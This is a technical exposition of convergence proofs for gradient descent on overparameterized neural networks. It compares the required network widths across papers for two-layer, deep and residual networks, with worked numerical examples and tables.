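The table applies the bounds to the two datasets of 1000 inputs for which Wu, Du and Ward measured the eigenvalues. It leaves out all constants, so only large differences are meaningful. The entry for momentum assumes a fixed matrix.

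| Method | Passes through the data, divided by log(1/ε) | Uncorrelated inputs | Correlated inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient descent, η of order λ0/n² | n²/λ0² | 28 million | 920 million |
| Gradient descent, η of order 1/‖H∞‖ | ‖H∞‖/λ0 | 15 | 8,800 |
| One random example per step | ‖H∞‖/λ0² | 78 | 270,000 |
| Momentum | √(‖H∞‖/λ0) | 4 | 94 |
| Natural gradient | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Faster training need not lead to a different network. With a fixed J, natural gradient steps and ordinary gradient steps are both combinations of the rows of J. Only one such combination fits the labels, so both methods end at the same point. Zhang, Martens and Grosse accordingly prove the same bound on test error for natural gradient descent as Arora and colleagues did for gradient descent. This argument no longer holds when the weights move far enough to alter H. *Rethinking Gauss-Newton for learning over-parameterized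 models* (Arbel, Menegaux and Wolinski, 2023) studies that case and again finds faster convergence than with gradient descent. In its experiments, the trained network did well on test data when training started from small random weights and used small steps, which gave up some of the speed.

### Cross-entropy and other losses

For a general loss Φ(u), the chain rule gives du/dt = −Hg, where g is the gradient of Φ with respect to the predictions. The loss then falls at rate gᵀHg, which is at least λ_min‖g‖². For the squared loss, g is u − y, so ‖g‖² equals 2Φ and the decay is exponential.

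With two classes, labels of ±1 and the cross-entropy loss, example i contributes log(1 + e^(−y_i u_i)), which approaches zero only as y_i u_i goes to infinity. Once the loss is small, each derivative is about as large as the example's own loss, so ‖g‖² can be as small as about Φ²/n. As long as the smallest eigenvalue of H stays above λ0/2, the loss is at most about 4n/(λ0 t), where t is counted from the moment the loss falls below log 2. This bound shrinks far more slowly than an exponential one.

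The neurons also never stop moving. A neuron's speed is at most Φ/√m, and a speed that falls like 1/t adds up to a distance that grows like log t. In the earlier single-input example, each active neuron moved by 2/√m to raise the prediction to 1. A cross-entropy loss of 10⁻⁶ requires a prediction of about 13.8, so the neurons must move almost 14 times as far. For any fixed width, the argument covers training only down to some positive loss. The required width grows with the square of log(1/ε), much more slowly than the 1/ε⁶ in Li and Liang's argument.

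One way around the problem is to change the loss so that its minimum is finite. Zhang, Martens and Grosse extend their theorem to losses that are strongly convex in the predictions, meaning that the slope increases at some minimum rate μ everywhere. They include cross-entropy with a quadratic penalty. If the penalty is 0.005u², for example, the best prediction for a label of 1 is about 3.4. If L is the largest rate at which the slope increases, each step of natural gradient descent multiplies the squared distance from the minimum by at most

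1 − 2ημL/(μ + L).

The theorem as printed measures the distance from the labels y, but its proof requires the gradient of the loss to be zero at y. For penalised cross-entropy, y must therefore be the predictions that minimise the loss, not the labels. The penalty must also be a function of the predictions u, so the theorem does not cover the more common penalty on the weights.

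## Later proofs that need fewer neurons

Du and colleagues' proof uses a width of order n⁶/(λ0⁴δ³), far more than the data seem to require. When training changes only the first layer, the n predictions are a function of md weights. If md is less than n, the network can fit almost no lists of labels exactly, so it needs at least n/d neurons to fit labels in general. For n = 1000 and d = 100, that is 10 neurons, while n⁶ is 10¹⁸. Montanari and Zhong (2020), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, cite a construction in which about 4n/d ReLU neurons (40 in this example) fit any labels on inputs in general position, though they think gradient-based training is unlikely to find it.

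Later proofs closed most of the gap between 10¹⁸ and 10 neurons. Comparisons of these proofs usually leave out constants and logarithms. For random inputs, they can also leave out λ0, because it stays above a positive constant as long as n grows no faster than a power of d.

### Bounding matrices instead of entries

Song and Yang used Bernstein's inequality to obtain a width of n⁴/λ0⁴, but that proof still bounds the entries of H one at a time. Their other theorems treat each neuron's contribution to H as a single random matrix. Let H_r be the matrix whose (i, j) entry is x_i·x_j if neuron r is on for both inputs and zero otherwise. Then H(0) is the average of m independent matrices H_r, each with mean H∞.

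The matrix version of Bernstein's inequality bounds the largest eigenvalue of the total error directly. It uses two numbers: α, an upper bound on the size of H_r − H∞ for a single neuron, and β, the size of the average of (H_r − H∞)². Size here means the largest absolute eigenvalue. With probability at least 1 − δ, the smallest eigenvalue of H(0) is at least ¾λ0 once m is of order

(β/λ0² + α/λ0) log(n/δ).

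For 1000 random inputs in 1000 dimensions, no H_r has an eigenvalue much above 4. With λ0 = δ = 0.1, the inequality then requires about 180,000 neurons, compared with 13 billion for the entry-by-entry bound.

In general α can be as large as n, but it is usually much smaller. When Song and Yang drew 1000 random neurons for 100 random inputs in 20 dimensions, the size of H_r − H∞ was at most 6 for every neuron.

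The width the proof requires for training also falls, from n⁴/λ0⁴ to n³α/λ0⁴, when the bound on a neuron's speed uses ‖X‖ instead of √n. Here X is the matrix whose rows are the inputs, and ‖X‖ is its largest singular value.

A further gain is possible if the inputs are nearly perpendicular. Suppose |x_i·x_j| ≤ θ/√n for every pair. When neurons move by up to R, the n diagonal entries of H still change by up to order R, but the n² other entries change only by order Rθ/√n. The square root of the sum of all the squared changes is then of order R√n(1 + θ) instead of Rn, so the neurons may move further. Song and Yang's final width is

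n²α(α + θ²)/λ0⁴.

For perpendicular inputs, α = ½ and θ = 0, so the width is n². For random inputs with n ≥ d, both α and θ² are of order n/d, so the width is n⁴/d².

For perpendicular inputs, a direct calculation shows that far fewer than n² neurons are enough. Moving a weight vector along x_i does not change its inner product with any other input, so training splits into n separate problems, one for each example. Under gradient flow, the error y_i − u_i never changes sign. If it is positive, the neurons with a_r = +1 that are active on x_i move away from the boundary and stay active, and one such neuron is enough to bring the error to zero. If it is negative, one active neuron with a_r = −1 is enough.

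A random neuron is active on x_i and has an output weight of a given sign with probability ¼. The chance that some example has no active neuron with a positive output weight, or none with a negative one, is at most 2n(¾)^m. For n = 1000, 35 neurons are enough to keep this chance below δ = 0.1, while n² would be a million neurons. In a network this narrow, H can change a lot during training, which the proofs discussed so far do not allow.

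### Bounding the combined movement

Du and colleagues and Song and Yang bound the distance that each neuron travels. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi instead bound the combined movement of all the neurons, which gives a much tighter result. Under gradient flow the combined speed of the weights is ‖Jᵀ(u − y)‖, while ‖u − y‖ falls at the rate ‖Jᵀ(u − y)‖²/‖u − y‖. This rate is at least √λ_min times the speed. So each unit of movement lowers ‖u − y‖ by at least √λ_min, and the whole path is no longer than

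‖u(0) − y‖/√λ_min.

If the activation function is smooth, the Jacobian changes gradually as the weights move. Let B be the largest rate at which the slope of the activation function changes. After a combined movement ρ, the change in J has a largest singular value of at most B‖X‖ρ/√m. The smallest singular value of J starts near √λ0, so it stays positive if this change is at most a fixed fraction of √λ0. With ρ of order √(n/λ0), the condition is that m be at least of order

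n‖X‖²/λ0².

For random inputs with n ≥ d, ‖X‖² is of order n/d, so the condition becomes md ≥ n²/λ0², up to a constant, where md is the number of weights. For n = 1000 and d = 100, it requires about 10,000 neurons.

Oymak and Soltanolkotabi count weights instead of neurons because a wide enough network can fit the data by training only its output weights a_r. They show that a width of order n log² n, divided by the smallest eigenvalue of the limiting matrix for the output layer, is enough to fit any labels this way. *Quadratic number of nodes is sufficient to learn a dataset* (2019) makes a similar point. A proof that requires more than n neurons therefore covers only networks that could fit the data without training the first layer. The same applies to Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's own result, since n²/d is at least n whenever n ≥ d.

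For the ReLU, J jumps when a neuron switches. Let D_i be the number of neurons that have switched for x_i. The largest singular value of the change in J, squared, is at most

‖X‖² max_i D_i / m.

The combined movement limits D_i. Only about 0.8mR neurons start within R of the boundary for x_i, so if D_i neurons have switched, at least half of them started at a distance of order D_i/m or more. Each of those has moved at least that far, and their squared movements add up to at least order D_i³/m². This total cannot exceed the squared combined movement, which is of order n/λ0, so D_i is at most of order (n/λ0)^(1/3) m^(2/3). Inserting this into the bound on J gives a width of order

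n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴,

which is n⁴/d³ for random inputs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi state this for d ≤ n ≤ cd², where c is a constant.

They also give a bound of n⁹‖X‖⁶/s⁴ for arbitrary inputs of length 1 with separation s. The large power of n corresponds to a very pessimistic lower bound on λ0, of order s/n². With Zhao Song's 2026 lower bound of order s/√(log n), the same formula gives n‖X‖⁶(log n)²/s⁴, which is smaller by a factor of n⁸, ignoring logarithms. Since ‖X‖² ≤ n, this is at most n⁴(log n)²/s⁴ for any dataset.

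### Which inputs the switches affect

The ReLU bound multiplies the largest number of switches for any one input by ‖X‖², which measures how strongly the inputs point in a common direction. The change in J is this large only if many neurons switch for many inputs at once. In *Improved Convergence Guarantees for Shallow Neural Networks*, Razborov (2022) showed that the neurons' combined movement is too small to cause this many switches when the inputs are random.

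Any d of the random d-dimensional inputs are spread out enough that the largest singular value of their matrix is constant, up to logarithms. This includes the d inputs with the most switched neurons, so the square of their part of the change in J is at most of order max_i D_i/m. Since D_i is at most of order n^(1/3) m^(2/3), this bound is small once m is well above n.

For the remaining inputs, let D be the smallest number of switches among the d chosen ones. None of the remaining inputs has more than D. Each chosen input accounts for a squared movement of at least order D³/m² along its own direction. Because the chosen inputs are spread out, these contributions add up almost as if the inputs were perpendicular, so dD³/m² is at most of order n. This gives

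D ≤ (n/d)^(1/3) m^(2/3),

up to constants and logarithms. The remaining inputs' part of the change in J, squared, is at most ‖X‖²D/m, which is of order (n/d)^(4/3)/m^(1/3). It is small once m is well above (n/d)⁴. The required width is therefore of order

max(n, n⁴/d⁴),

or 10,000 neurons for n = 1000 and d = 100. If d is larger than n^(3/4), a width slightly above n is enough.

Razborov's theorem also covers gradient descent that trains both layers. With finite steps, a neuron with a large output weight could then greatly change the predictions by switching on or off. Razborov rules this out using the known fact that ‖w_r‖² − a_r² stays constant for every neuron in a ReLU network under gradient flow. A discrete version implies that, during a step, a neuron either keeps a small output weight or switches for only a few inputs.

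### Relying on the output layer

*On the Proof of Global Convergence of Gradient Descent* (Nguyen, 2021) avoids counting switches. When both layers learn, H + G governs the predictions, so it is enough to keep the smallest eigenvalue of G, the matrix built from the hidden neurons' outputs, positive. G is much easier to control than H because a ReLU's output never changes by more than its input, whether or not the neuron switches.

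For gradient flow, the calculation is almost the same as for smooth activation functions. Let λ_G be the smallest eigenvalue of the infinite-width limit of G. The combined movement ρ is of order √(n/λ_G). It changes the matrix of hidden outputs, divided by √m, by at most ‖X‖ρ/√m. This change is a small fraction of √λ_G if m is at least of order n‖X‖²/λ_G². So n²/d neurons are enough for random inputs when both layers learn, even with the ReLU.

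Nguyen's theorem covers gradient descent with finite steps. Its proof treats the first layer's training as a disturbance instead of as progress, so the output layer has to learn faster than the first. LeCun's initialization, which is common in practice, makes it learn faster. For inputs of length about √d, this initialization gives the first-layer weights variance 1/d and the output weights variance 1/m. When the network is rescaled to match Du and colleagues' network, the output weights learn m/d times as fast as the first-layer weights. For random inputs with n ≥ d, the theorem requires a width of order n².

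Nguyen also shows that n neurons are enough with a special initialization, in which the output weights are zero and the first-layer weights are multiplied by a large factor. The hidden outputs are then so large that small changes in the output weights fit the labels, and changes in the first layer have little effect.

If both layers learn at the same rate, Razborov's result needs the same width as when only the first layer is trained. If the output weights learn well over n/d times as fast as the first-layer weights, a width slightly above n is enough. With a learning-rate ratio of m/d, LeCun's initialization meets this condition once m is well above n. Razborov's own conversion uses a ratio of m/n instead and gives n²/d neurons. Proofs that rely on G alone need at least n neurons, because G has a zero eigenvalue whenever m < n.

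### The bounds in a common setting

These theorems make different assumptions, so their exponents are not directly comparable. Razborov translated most of them into one setting: a ReLU network with one hidden layer, the squared loss, arbitrary labels, and inputs drawn uniformly from the unit sphere, with n much larger than d. The table follows this translation and omits constants and logarithmic factors.

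| Proof | Layers trained | Width | For n = 1000, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du and colleagues | first | n⁶ | 10¹⁸ |
| Song and Yang | first | n⁴/d² | 10⁸ |
| Oymak and Soltanolkotabi | first | n⁴/d³ | 10⁶ |
| Nguyen | both, LeCun's initialization | n² | 10⁶ |
| Razborov | first, or both at the same rate | max(n, n⁴/d⁴) | 10⁴ |
| Razborov | both, output layer much faster | n | 10³ |
| Lower limit from counting weights | first | n/d | 10 |

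Part of the progress comes from assuming random inputs. Razborov notes that a closer analysis of Du and colleagues' proof would already give n⁶/d for such inputs, which is 10¹⁶ in the example. For arbitrary inputs, the bounds depend on λ0 and ‖X‖. In the worst case, ‖X‖² = n, the formula n‖X‖⁶/λ0⁴ equals Song and Yang's n⁴/λ0⁴.

Results with the exponent 2 are especially easy to confuse. Song and Yang's proof requires n² neurons when the inputs are nearly perpendicular, Nguyen's requires n² neurons when both layers are trained, and Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's requires n² weights when the activation function is smooth. *Subquadratic Overparameterization for Shallow Neural Networks* (Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues, 2021) lists Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's n² result as a ReLU result, but their ReLU theorem requires n⁴/d³ neurons, or n⁴/d² weights.

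### Smooth activations and larger outputs

For smooth activation functions, proofs require a number of weights much closer to n. Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues show that about n^1.5 weights are enough when both layers are trained. For n = 1000 and d = 100, this is about 316 neurons, fewer than the number of examples.

Their argument starts from a general condition on the initial weights. Let μ and ν be the smallest and largest singular values of the Jacobian at the start, and let b be the rate at which the Jacobian can change as the weights move. The smallest singular value stays above μ/2 within a distance μ/(2b) of the start. For the squared loss, gradient flow travels at most a distance of order ν√Φ(0)/μ², where Φ(0) is the initial loss. The second distance is smaller than the first if Φ(0) is at most of order

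μ⁶/(b²ν²).

Song and colleagues then choose the initial size of the weights in each layer so that a moderately wide network meets this condition. The probability of failure shrinks exponentially as the network gets wider. They point out that the failure probability in Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's guarantee includes a 1/n term that remains even at infinite width.

Montanari and Zhong reach n weights, up to logarithms, by making the network's output larger. They multiply the output by a factor A and train only the first layer with gradient flow. The neurons start in pairs with equal weight vectors and opposite output signs, so the initial predictions are zero for any A. Their theorem assumes random inputs and an activation function with a bounded second derivative. It guarantees exponential convergence if md exceeds n by a logarithmic factor and A is at least of order

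√(n²/(md)).

This condition follows from the earlier calculation for smooth activations. Multiplying the output by A also multiplies the Jacobian by A, so the weights have to move only 1/A as far. The relative change in the Jacobian falls by the same factor, and the condition md ≥ n² becomes md ≥ n²/A². With A = 1, this is Oymak and Soltanolkotabi's bound. When md is close to n, A has to be about √n, which is about 32 for n = 1000.

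The same method works for the ReLU. With probability 1, no neuron starts on a boundary. For any such start with a positive definite H(0), a large enough A makes the network fit the labels before any neuron reaches a boundary. H then stays constant, so the network only has to be wide enough for H(0) to be positive definite. The minimum width therefore depends heavily on whether the scale of the output is fixed in advance. A larger A also keeps the network closer to its linear approximation.

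In *Memorization and Optimization in Deep Neural Networks with Minimum Over-parameterization*, Bombari, Amani and Mondelli (2022) study deep networks with smooth activation functions. They show that the smallest eigenvalue of the initial Gram matrix is large if there are slightly more than n weights between the last two hidden layers, so the whole network can have as few as about √n neurons. They also prove that gradient descent converges from a suitably chosen starting point.

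### Classification

A classifier only has to get the sign of each prediction right, whereas zero squared loss requires matching n values exactly. Ji and Telgarsky (2019), in *Polylogarithmic width suffices for gradient descent to achieve arbitrarily small test error*, use this weaker requirement to show that two-layer ReLU networks can have a width that grows only like a power of the logarithms of n, 1/ε and 1/δ, where ε is the target test error rate. Gradient descent needs about 1/ε steps and 1/ε² training examples.

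Their analysis uses a margin γ instead of λ0. In the linear approximation of the network, γ is the largest number for which a single weight change of length 1 can move every prediction at least γ towards its label. When the labels follow a simple pattern, γ can stay constant as n grows.

For random labels of ±1, the margin γ shrinks as n grows. It is the smallest of the n movements towards the labels, so it is at most their average, which for a weight change of length 1 is at most √(yᵀHy)/n. For random signs, the expected value of yᵀHy is the sum of H's diagonal entries, about n/2. So γ is typically at most about 0.7/√n, which is 0.022 for n = 1000. Ji and Telgarsky's width also grows with a power of 1/γ, so it is no longer logarithmic in n for random labels. Their theorem covers many classification problems with far narrower networks, but it does not replace the bounds for arbitrary labels.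 Song, Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues add that it guarantees only a weaker form of convergence, for an average over the training steps.

Some classification results do cover arbitrary labels. According to Montanari and Zhong, Amit Daniely proved in 2020 that for Gaussian inputs an efficient algorithm can fit every label once the number of weights, md, is at least of order n(log d)⁴. This is within a logarithmic factor of the number of training examples, n, but the result only requires the network's outputs to have the correct signs.

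### How narrow the network can be

Song and Yang state two open problems about ReLU networks and credit them to Yin Tat Lee. The first is to prove convergence when m is n times a power of log(n/δ). The second is to prove it when md is that size, which would reduce the required width by a further factor of d. In both, the required width may also depend on quantities such as λ0.

Later theorems answer the first question in several cases. For random inputs, Razborov's proof needs a width of n times a factor that grows slightly faster than any power of log n, provided that d is larger than n^(3/4) or the output layer learns fast enough. Because of that factor, the result falls slightly short of the problem as stated. Nguyen's proof allows a width of exactly n by starting from specially chosen weights. It works whenever some choice of the first-layer weights makes the hidden outputs for the n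 inputs linearly independent.

On the second question, Montanari and Zhong's theorem allows the number of weights, md, to be close to n, but with smooth activation functions and an enlarged output. The example of perpendicular inputs also allows this, with the ReLU and the original scaling. There m is of order log(n/δ) and d = n, so md is of order n log(n/δ). None of these results covers ReLU networks with the original scaling and md close to n when the inputs are random and n is much larger than d.

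The obstacle there is not the total number of switches. For random inputs, the squared changes in the inner products w_r·x_i add up to at most about ‖X‖²n, or n²/d, over all mn pairs of a neuron and an input. If a share p of the pairs switch, these changes add up to at least order mnp³. So p is at most of order

(n/(md))^(1/3).

If md = 1000n, for example, at most about a tenth of the pairs switch, ignoring constant factors. As md/n grows, almost all pairs keep their initial state.

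The switches might, however, be concentrated on a few inputs. If m is smaller than n, a combined movement of order √n is enough to switch off every neuron for one input. The network could then no longer change its prediction on that input, and H would have a zero eigenvalue even though very few of the mn pairs had switched. A proof for narrower networks has to show that gradient descent does not move the weights in this way, and the length of the path alone is not enough to show it. In Razborov's experiments on synthetic data, training had difficulty when the whole initial error was on a single example.

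## Extensions to deep networks and other architectures

In November 2018, a month after Du and colleagues posted their two-layer theorem, three groups posted proofs for networks of any depth. One of these papers, *Gradient Descent Finds Global Minima of Deep Neural Networks* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2019), extends the Gram matrix argument directly to deep networks. Simon Du and Xiyu Zhai co-wrote both this paper and the two-layer one.

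Write x^(l) for the list of outputs of hidden layer l, with x^(0) = x. A plain network with L hidden layers of m neurons each computes

x^(l) = √(c/m) σ(W^(l) x^(l−1)) for l = 1, …, L, and f(x) = a·x^(L).

σ is the activation function, applied to each entry, and W^(l) is the weight matrix of layer l. All weights start as independent standard Gaussians, and gradient descent trains all of them. The constant c keeps the length of x^(l) close to 1 at the start. For the ReLU, c is 2 because on average it removes half of the squared length.

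### One matrix per layer

The Jacobian now has a block of columns for each layer, so the Gram matrix is a sum:

H = H^(1) + … + H^(L) + G.

H^(l) contains the inner products of the derivatives with respect to W^(l), and G contains those with respect to the output weights. All L + 1 matrices are positive semidefinite, so vᵀHv is at least vᵀH^(l)v for any layer l. If the smallest eigenvalue of one layer's matrix stays above a positive constant, the error shrinks exponentially, regardless of the other layers' matrices.

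Du, Lee and colleagues use the last hidden layer, where

H^(L)_ij = (x_i^(L−1)·x_j^(L−1)) × (c/m) Σ_r a_r² σ′(w_r·x_i^(L−1)) σ′(w_r·x_j^(L−1))

and w_r is the r-th row of W^(L). This is the two-layer matrix again, with the outputs of layer L − 1 in place of the inputs. The lower layers act as a preprocessing step, but one that is random at the start and changes during training.

Ignoring the other layers in the proof gives a slower guaranteed rate of convergence. In a wide ReLU network, each of the L + 1 matrices that sum to H has diagonal entries close to 1, so the eigenvalues of H average about L + 1, while those of H^(L) average only about 1.

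The limiting matrix follows from a recursion. Set K^(0)_ij = x_i·x_j and

K^(l)_ij = c × the average of σ(z)σ(z′),

where z and z′ are Gaussian with variances K^(l−1)_ii and K^(l−1)_jj and covariance K^(l−1)_ij. A random neuron in layer l receives exactly such a pair of signals from examples i and j, and the inner product of the layer's outputs is an average over m neurons. The limit of H^(L)_ij is then c K^(L−1)_ij times the average of σ′(z)σ′(z′). Call its smallest eigenvalue λ_L. It is positive if no two inputs are parallel.

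The recursion is easy to follow for the ReLU. Two inputs with inner product 0.8 produce first-layer outputs with inner product 0.827 and second-layer outputs with inner product 0.849. For networks with one, two and three hidden layers, λ_L is 0.364, 0.330 and 0.302. (The first value is twice the earlier 0.182 because of the factor c = 2.)

### Plain and residual networks

The theorem for plain networks requires a smooth activation function: its slope must be bounded and change at a bounded rate. It must also be analytic and not a polynomial. The standard example is softplus, log(1 + e^z), which looks like a ReLU with a rounded corner. The required width is of order

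2^(O(L)) × max(n⁴/λ_L⁴, n² log(Ln/δ)/λ_L², n/δ),

where O(L) means at most a constant times L. The first term keeps the Gram matrix stable during training, the second brings it close to its limit at the start, and the third keeps the layers' outputs near their normal length. Each step then multiplies the squared error by at most 1 − ηλ_L/2, for a step size η of order λ_L/(2^(O(L)) n²).

The required width m grows as n⁴, rather than n⁶ as in the two-layer ReLU theorem, because no neuron switches abruptly. If the neurons move by R in the root-mean-square sense, each entry of H changes by order R and the matrix by at most order nR, so R can be as large as order λ_L/n. The neurons actually move by order n/(λ_L√m), which stays within this limit when m is at least of order n⁴/λ_L⁴. The proof has to use an average movement because an individual neuron in a deep network may not stay close to its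 starting point.

Residual networks, which He and colleagues introduced in 2016 to make very deep networks trainable, add each layer's output to its input. Du, Lee and colleagues study the version

x^(l) = x^(l−1) + (c′/(L√m)) σ(W^(l) x^(l−1)) for l = 2, …, L,

with a constant c′ below 1. The main term in the required width is now n⁴/(λ_L⁴L⁶), with no exponential in L.

The required width grows with depth, although this formula appears to imply the opposite. The factor 1/L in front of each layer also enters its derivatives, so λ_L contains a factor 1/L². Substituting λ_L = μ/L² gives a width of n⁴L²/μ⁴ and (n²L²/μ²) log(1/ε) steps. The paper's own summary includes the L² in the width but omits it from the number of steps. The factor 1/L² in λ_L comes from the choice of the last hidden layer. The first layer and the output layer have no factor 1/L, so their matrices do not shrink in this way.

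### How a small change grows with depth

Suppose training has changed every weight matrix a little. The output of layer l then changes for two reasons: its own weights have moved, and so has its input. In a plain network the proof bounds the second effect by

change in x^(l) ≤ C × change in x^(l−1).

For softplus, the proof's estimates make C about 4, so a change in the first layer can grow by a factor of 4¹⁰, about a million, over ten layers. The gradient contains the same product of weight matrices, so the bound on how far the weights move also grows like C^L, where L is the number of layers. The ratio of this bound to the distance the proof allows therefore grows like C^(2L), and the required width grows like C^(4L), which is about 10²⁴ for ten layers.

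In the residual network, the old output passes through unchanged and the layer adds only a correction of order 1/L. The multiplier per layer is 1 + C″/L, and

(1 + C″/L)^L < e^(C″)

for every L. With c′ = ½ and the same estimates as before, C″ is 2, so a change grows by a factor of at most 7.4 at any depth. The scaling by 1/L matters as much as the skip connection. Without it, the multiplier would be 1 + C″ and the growth would be exponential again. In practice, people get a similar effect by starting the added branches with small weights.

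### Is the exponential real?

Du, Lee and colleagues write in a footnote that they do not mean to imply that plain networks necessarily depend exponentially on depth, and that ReLU with careful initialization may avoid this dependence. Their theorems compare two upper bounds, and an upper bound for plain networks cannot show that those networks do badly.

The multiplier of 4 is pessimistic because it allows for a change in the direction that the random matrix W^(l) stretches most, by about 2√m. The matrix stretches a typical direction by only √m, which the factor 1/√m cancels. In a ReLU network with c = 2, half the neurons are on, so a typical small change keeps its size from layer to layer.

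For softplus, however, some of the exponential dependence on depth is real. Each layer multiplies a typical squared change by about 0.32 (c times the average of σ′(z)²). The squared distance between two examples shrinks by the same factor, so after enough layers all examples look nearly the same. With ten hidden layers, λ_L is at most about 1.2 × 10⁻⁵ even for two perpendicular inputs, so 1/λ_L⁴ multiplies the required width by another 5 × 10¹⁹. Even with the other ten matrices added, the smallest eigenvalue is at most about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴, so a very wide plain softplus network with this initialization does train exponentially more slowly as it gets deeper. Skip connections prevent this because they pass the difference between two inputs to later layers.

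The advantage of residual networks depends on the activation function. In *A Convergence Theory for Deep Learning via Over-Parameterization*, Allen-Zhu, Li and Song (2018) dispute the claim of an exponential improvement, because they prove polynomial bounds for ReLU networks both with and without residual connections. They also object that the smallest eigenvalue in the theorem behind that claim may itself depend on depth, which the softplus calculation confirms.

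### Deep ReLU networks

Allen-Zhu and colleagues train the hidden layers of a plain ReLU network and keep an additional input layer and the output layer fixed. They fix these layers because, if every layer is trained, some parameter choices make the network behave as if only the output layer were trained. Training only the output layer is a convex problem, so analyzing it would reveal little about deep learning.

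Their data assumption is a minimum separation s between inputs of length 1, with s at most a constant over L. All inputs share the same last coordinate, 1/√2, which rules out opposite inputs. For a network with a single output, and leaving out logarithms, the current version requires a width of order

n²⁴L¹²/s⁸

and (n⁶L²/s²) log(1/ε) steps. The first version had an extra factor of log²(1/ε) in the width, which they removed after readers objected. Du, Lee and colleagues' paper still compares itself with an older bound, n³⁰L³⁰ log²(1/ε).

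To avoid exponential dependence on depth, Allen-Zhu and colleagues bound the product of many layers as a whole. Multiplying separate bounds for each layer would give 2^L, because a single layer can double the length of some vector. But the layers have independent random weights, so the direction that one layer stretches most is unrelated to the direction of the previous layer's output. Allen-Zhu and colleagues show that, before training, no vector grows by more than a factor of a constant times √L, however many of the layers it passes through.

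They also need the examples to stay apart. Here the ReLU behaves much better than softplus. For a small angle θ between two hidden outputs, the recursion for K^(l) gives an angle of about θ − θ²/(3π) after one more layer, and so about

θ/(1 + Lθ/(3π))

after L layers. If θ is at most 1/L, the whole network reduces it by no more than about 10%. This is why the separation between hidden outputs falls only by a constant factor when s is at most of order 1/L.

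During training, neurons switch in every layer, and switches in one layer alter the inputs to the next. Suppose the weight matrices are scaled so that their largest singular values start at about 2, and let ω be the largest singular value of the change in any matrix. Then the share of neurons that switch for a given example is at most of order ω^(2/3)L, and no hidden output changes by more than order ωL^(5/2), up to logarithms. Within one layer, each bound would follow easily from the other, but repeating that argument layer by layer would multiply the constants. The proof therefore establishes both bounds together in a single induction over the layers.

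As a corollary, the entries of the neural tangent kernel change by at most a fraction of order ω^(1/3)L³. Jacot and colleagues had shown that the kernel stays constant at infinite width. The corollary bounds its change at finite width for ReLU networks of any depth.

The last step is to bound the gradient from below. For one output, the squared length of the gradient is (u − y)ᵀH(u − y), so a lower bound that holds for every error vector u − y also bounds the smallest eigenvalue of H. The argument considers the example with the largest error and the neurons in the last hidden layer that are close to the boundary for this example but not for any other. About a fraction s/n of all neurons are like this. Redrawing a small part of such a neuron's weights can turn it on or off for this example without changing whether it is on for the others. The other examples contribute the same amount to the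 gradient in both cases, so they can cancel the first example's contribution in at most one of them. Du and colleagues' proof that λ0 is positive uses the same observation. In units where H^(L) has diagonal entries of order 1, this argument gives a lower bound of order s/n² on its smallest eigenvalue.

### From n²⁴ to n⁸

The power 24 is easy to trace. Switching neurons disturb the gradient by an amount proportional to ω^(1/3), and the proof needs

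ω^(1/3) ≤ s/(n³L²), or ω ≤ s³/(n⁹L⁶).

The bound on how far the weights travel is n³/(s√m). It is smaller than the permitted ω once √m exceeds n¹²L⁶/s⁴, or equivalently once m exceeds n²⁴L¹²/s⁸. The cube root, which comes from the kink in the ReLU, is the main reason these exponents are so large. Allen-Zhu and colleagues make the same point, and add that they did not try to optimise the exponents.

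Zou and Gu improved both sides of this comparison. Their lower bound on the gradient uses the errors of all examples, where the earlier one kept only the largest, and this raises the bound on the smallest eigenvalue from s/n² to s/n. They also measure the path more carefully. The earlier proof combined the longest possible steps with the slowest possible progress, but a long step means a large gradient and therefore fast progress. The weights then travel at most about n/√(sm), and they may travel s^1.5/(n³L⁶). Together these give a width of

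n⁸L¹²/s⁴

and (n²L²/s) log(1/ε) steps. Their theorem for stochastic gradient descent is much weaker. With B examples per step, it needs a width of n¹⁷L¹²/(B⁴s⁸).

For a general lower bound λ on the smallest eigenvalue, the same calculation gives a width of n⁴L¹²/λ⁴, which has the same factor n⁴/λ⁴ as the theorem for smooth activations. The value s/n for λ is still pessimistic. In a wide ReLU network, the limit of H^(L) is twice the two-layer matrix H∞ for the hidden outputs, which stay about as far apart as the inputs. Zhao Song's 2026 lower bound for H∞ therefore applies to this limit and gives λ of order s/√(log n), which would reduce the width to n⁴L¹²/s⁴, ignoring logarithms.

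### Separating only the classes

The third paper of November 2018, *Stochastic Gradient Descent Optimizes Over-parameterized Deep ReLU Networks* (Zou, Cao and colleagues, 2018), is about classification. It requires a distance s only between inputs with different labels, so the training set can contain two nearly identical photographs of cats.

This works because the cross-entropy loss and similar losses always push the prediction for a positive example up and that for a negative example down, so near-duplicates with the same label move the weights in the same direction. With the squared loss, near-duplicates can have errors of opposite signs even if their labels agree, and their contributions to the gradient then almost cancel. The assumption also suits large datasets better, because the smallest distance between any two inputs tends to zero as a dataset grows, whereas the gap between two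 classes may stay the same. For random labels the advantage mostly disappears, since close pairs often get different labels.

In the version of November 2018, a width of order n²⁶L³⁸/s⁸ is enough for gradient descent to classify every training example correctly. Reducing the cross-entropy loss to ε adds a term that grows like 1/ε. The width depends polynomially on depth for the same reason as in Allen-Zhu and colleagues' proof, but here the bound on a product of layers is of order L instead of √L. Allen-Zhu and colleagues have a similar result for cross-entropy with any number of classes, but require all inputs to be separated.

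The table gives these bounds for n = 1000, L = 10 and s = 0.1, leaving out constants and logarithms. The row for plain softplus networks uses C = 4 and the upper limit on λ_L given by two perpendicular inputs, and the row for residual networks assumes μ = 0.1.

| Proof | Network | Width | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Du, Lee and colleagues | plain, smooth | 2^(O(L)) n⁴/λ_L⁴ | over 10⁵⁵ |
| Du, Lee and colleagues | residual, smooth | n⁴L²/μ⁴ | 10¹⁸ |
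| Allen-Zhu and colleagues | plain, ReLU | n²⁴L¹²/s⁸ | 10⁹² |
| Zou and colleagues | plain, ReLU, classification | n²⁶L³⁸/s⁸ | 10¹²⁴ |
| Zou and Gu | plain, ReLU | n⁸L¹²/s⁴ | 10⁴⁰ |

The polynomial bounds can be larger than the others. Du, Lee and colleagues point out that commonly used plain networks have around 16 layers, while ImageNet has about a million images. At those sizes, the exponent of n affects the bound more than the dependence on L does, unless λ_L is tiny.

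### Convolutional networks

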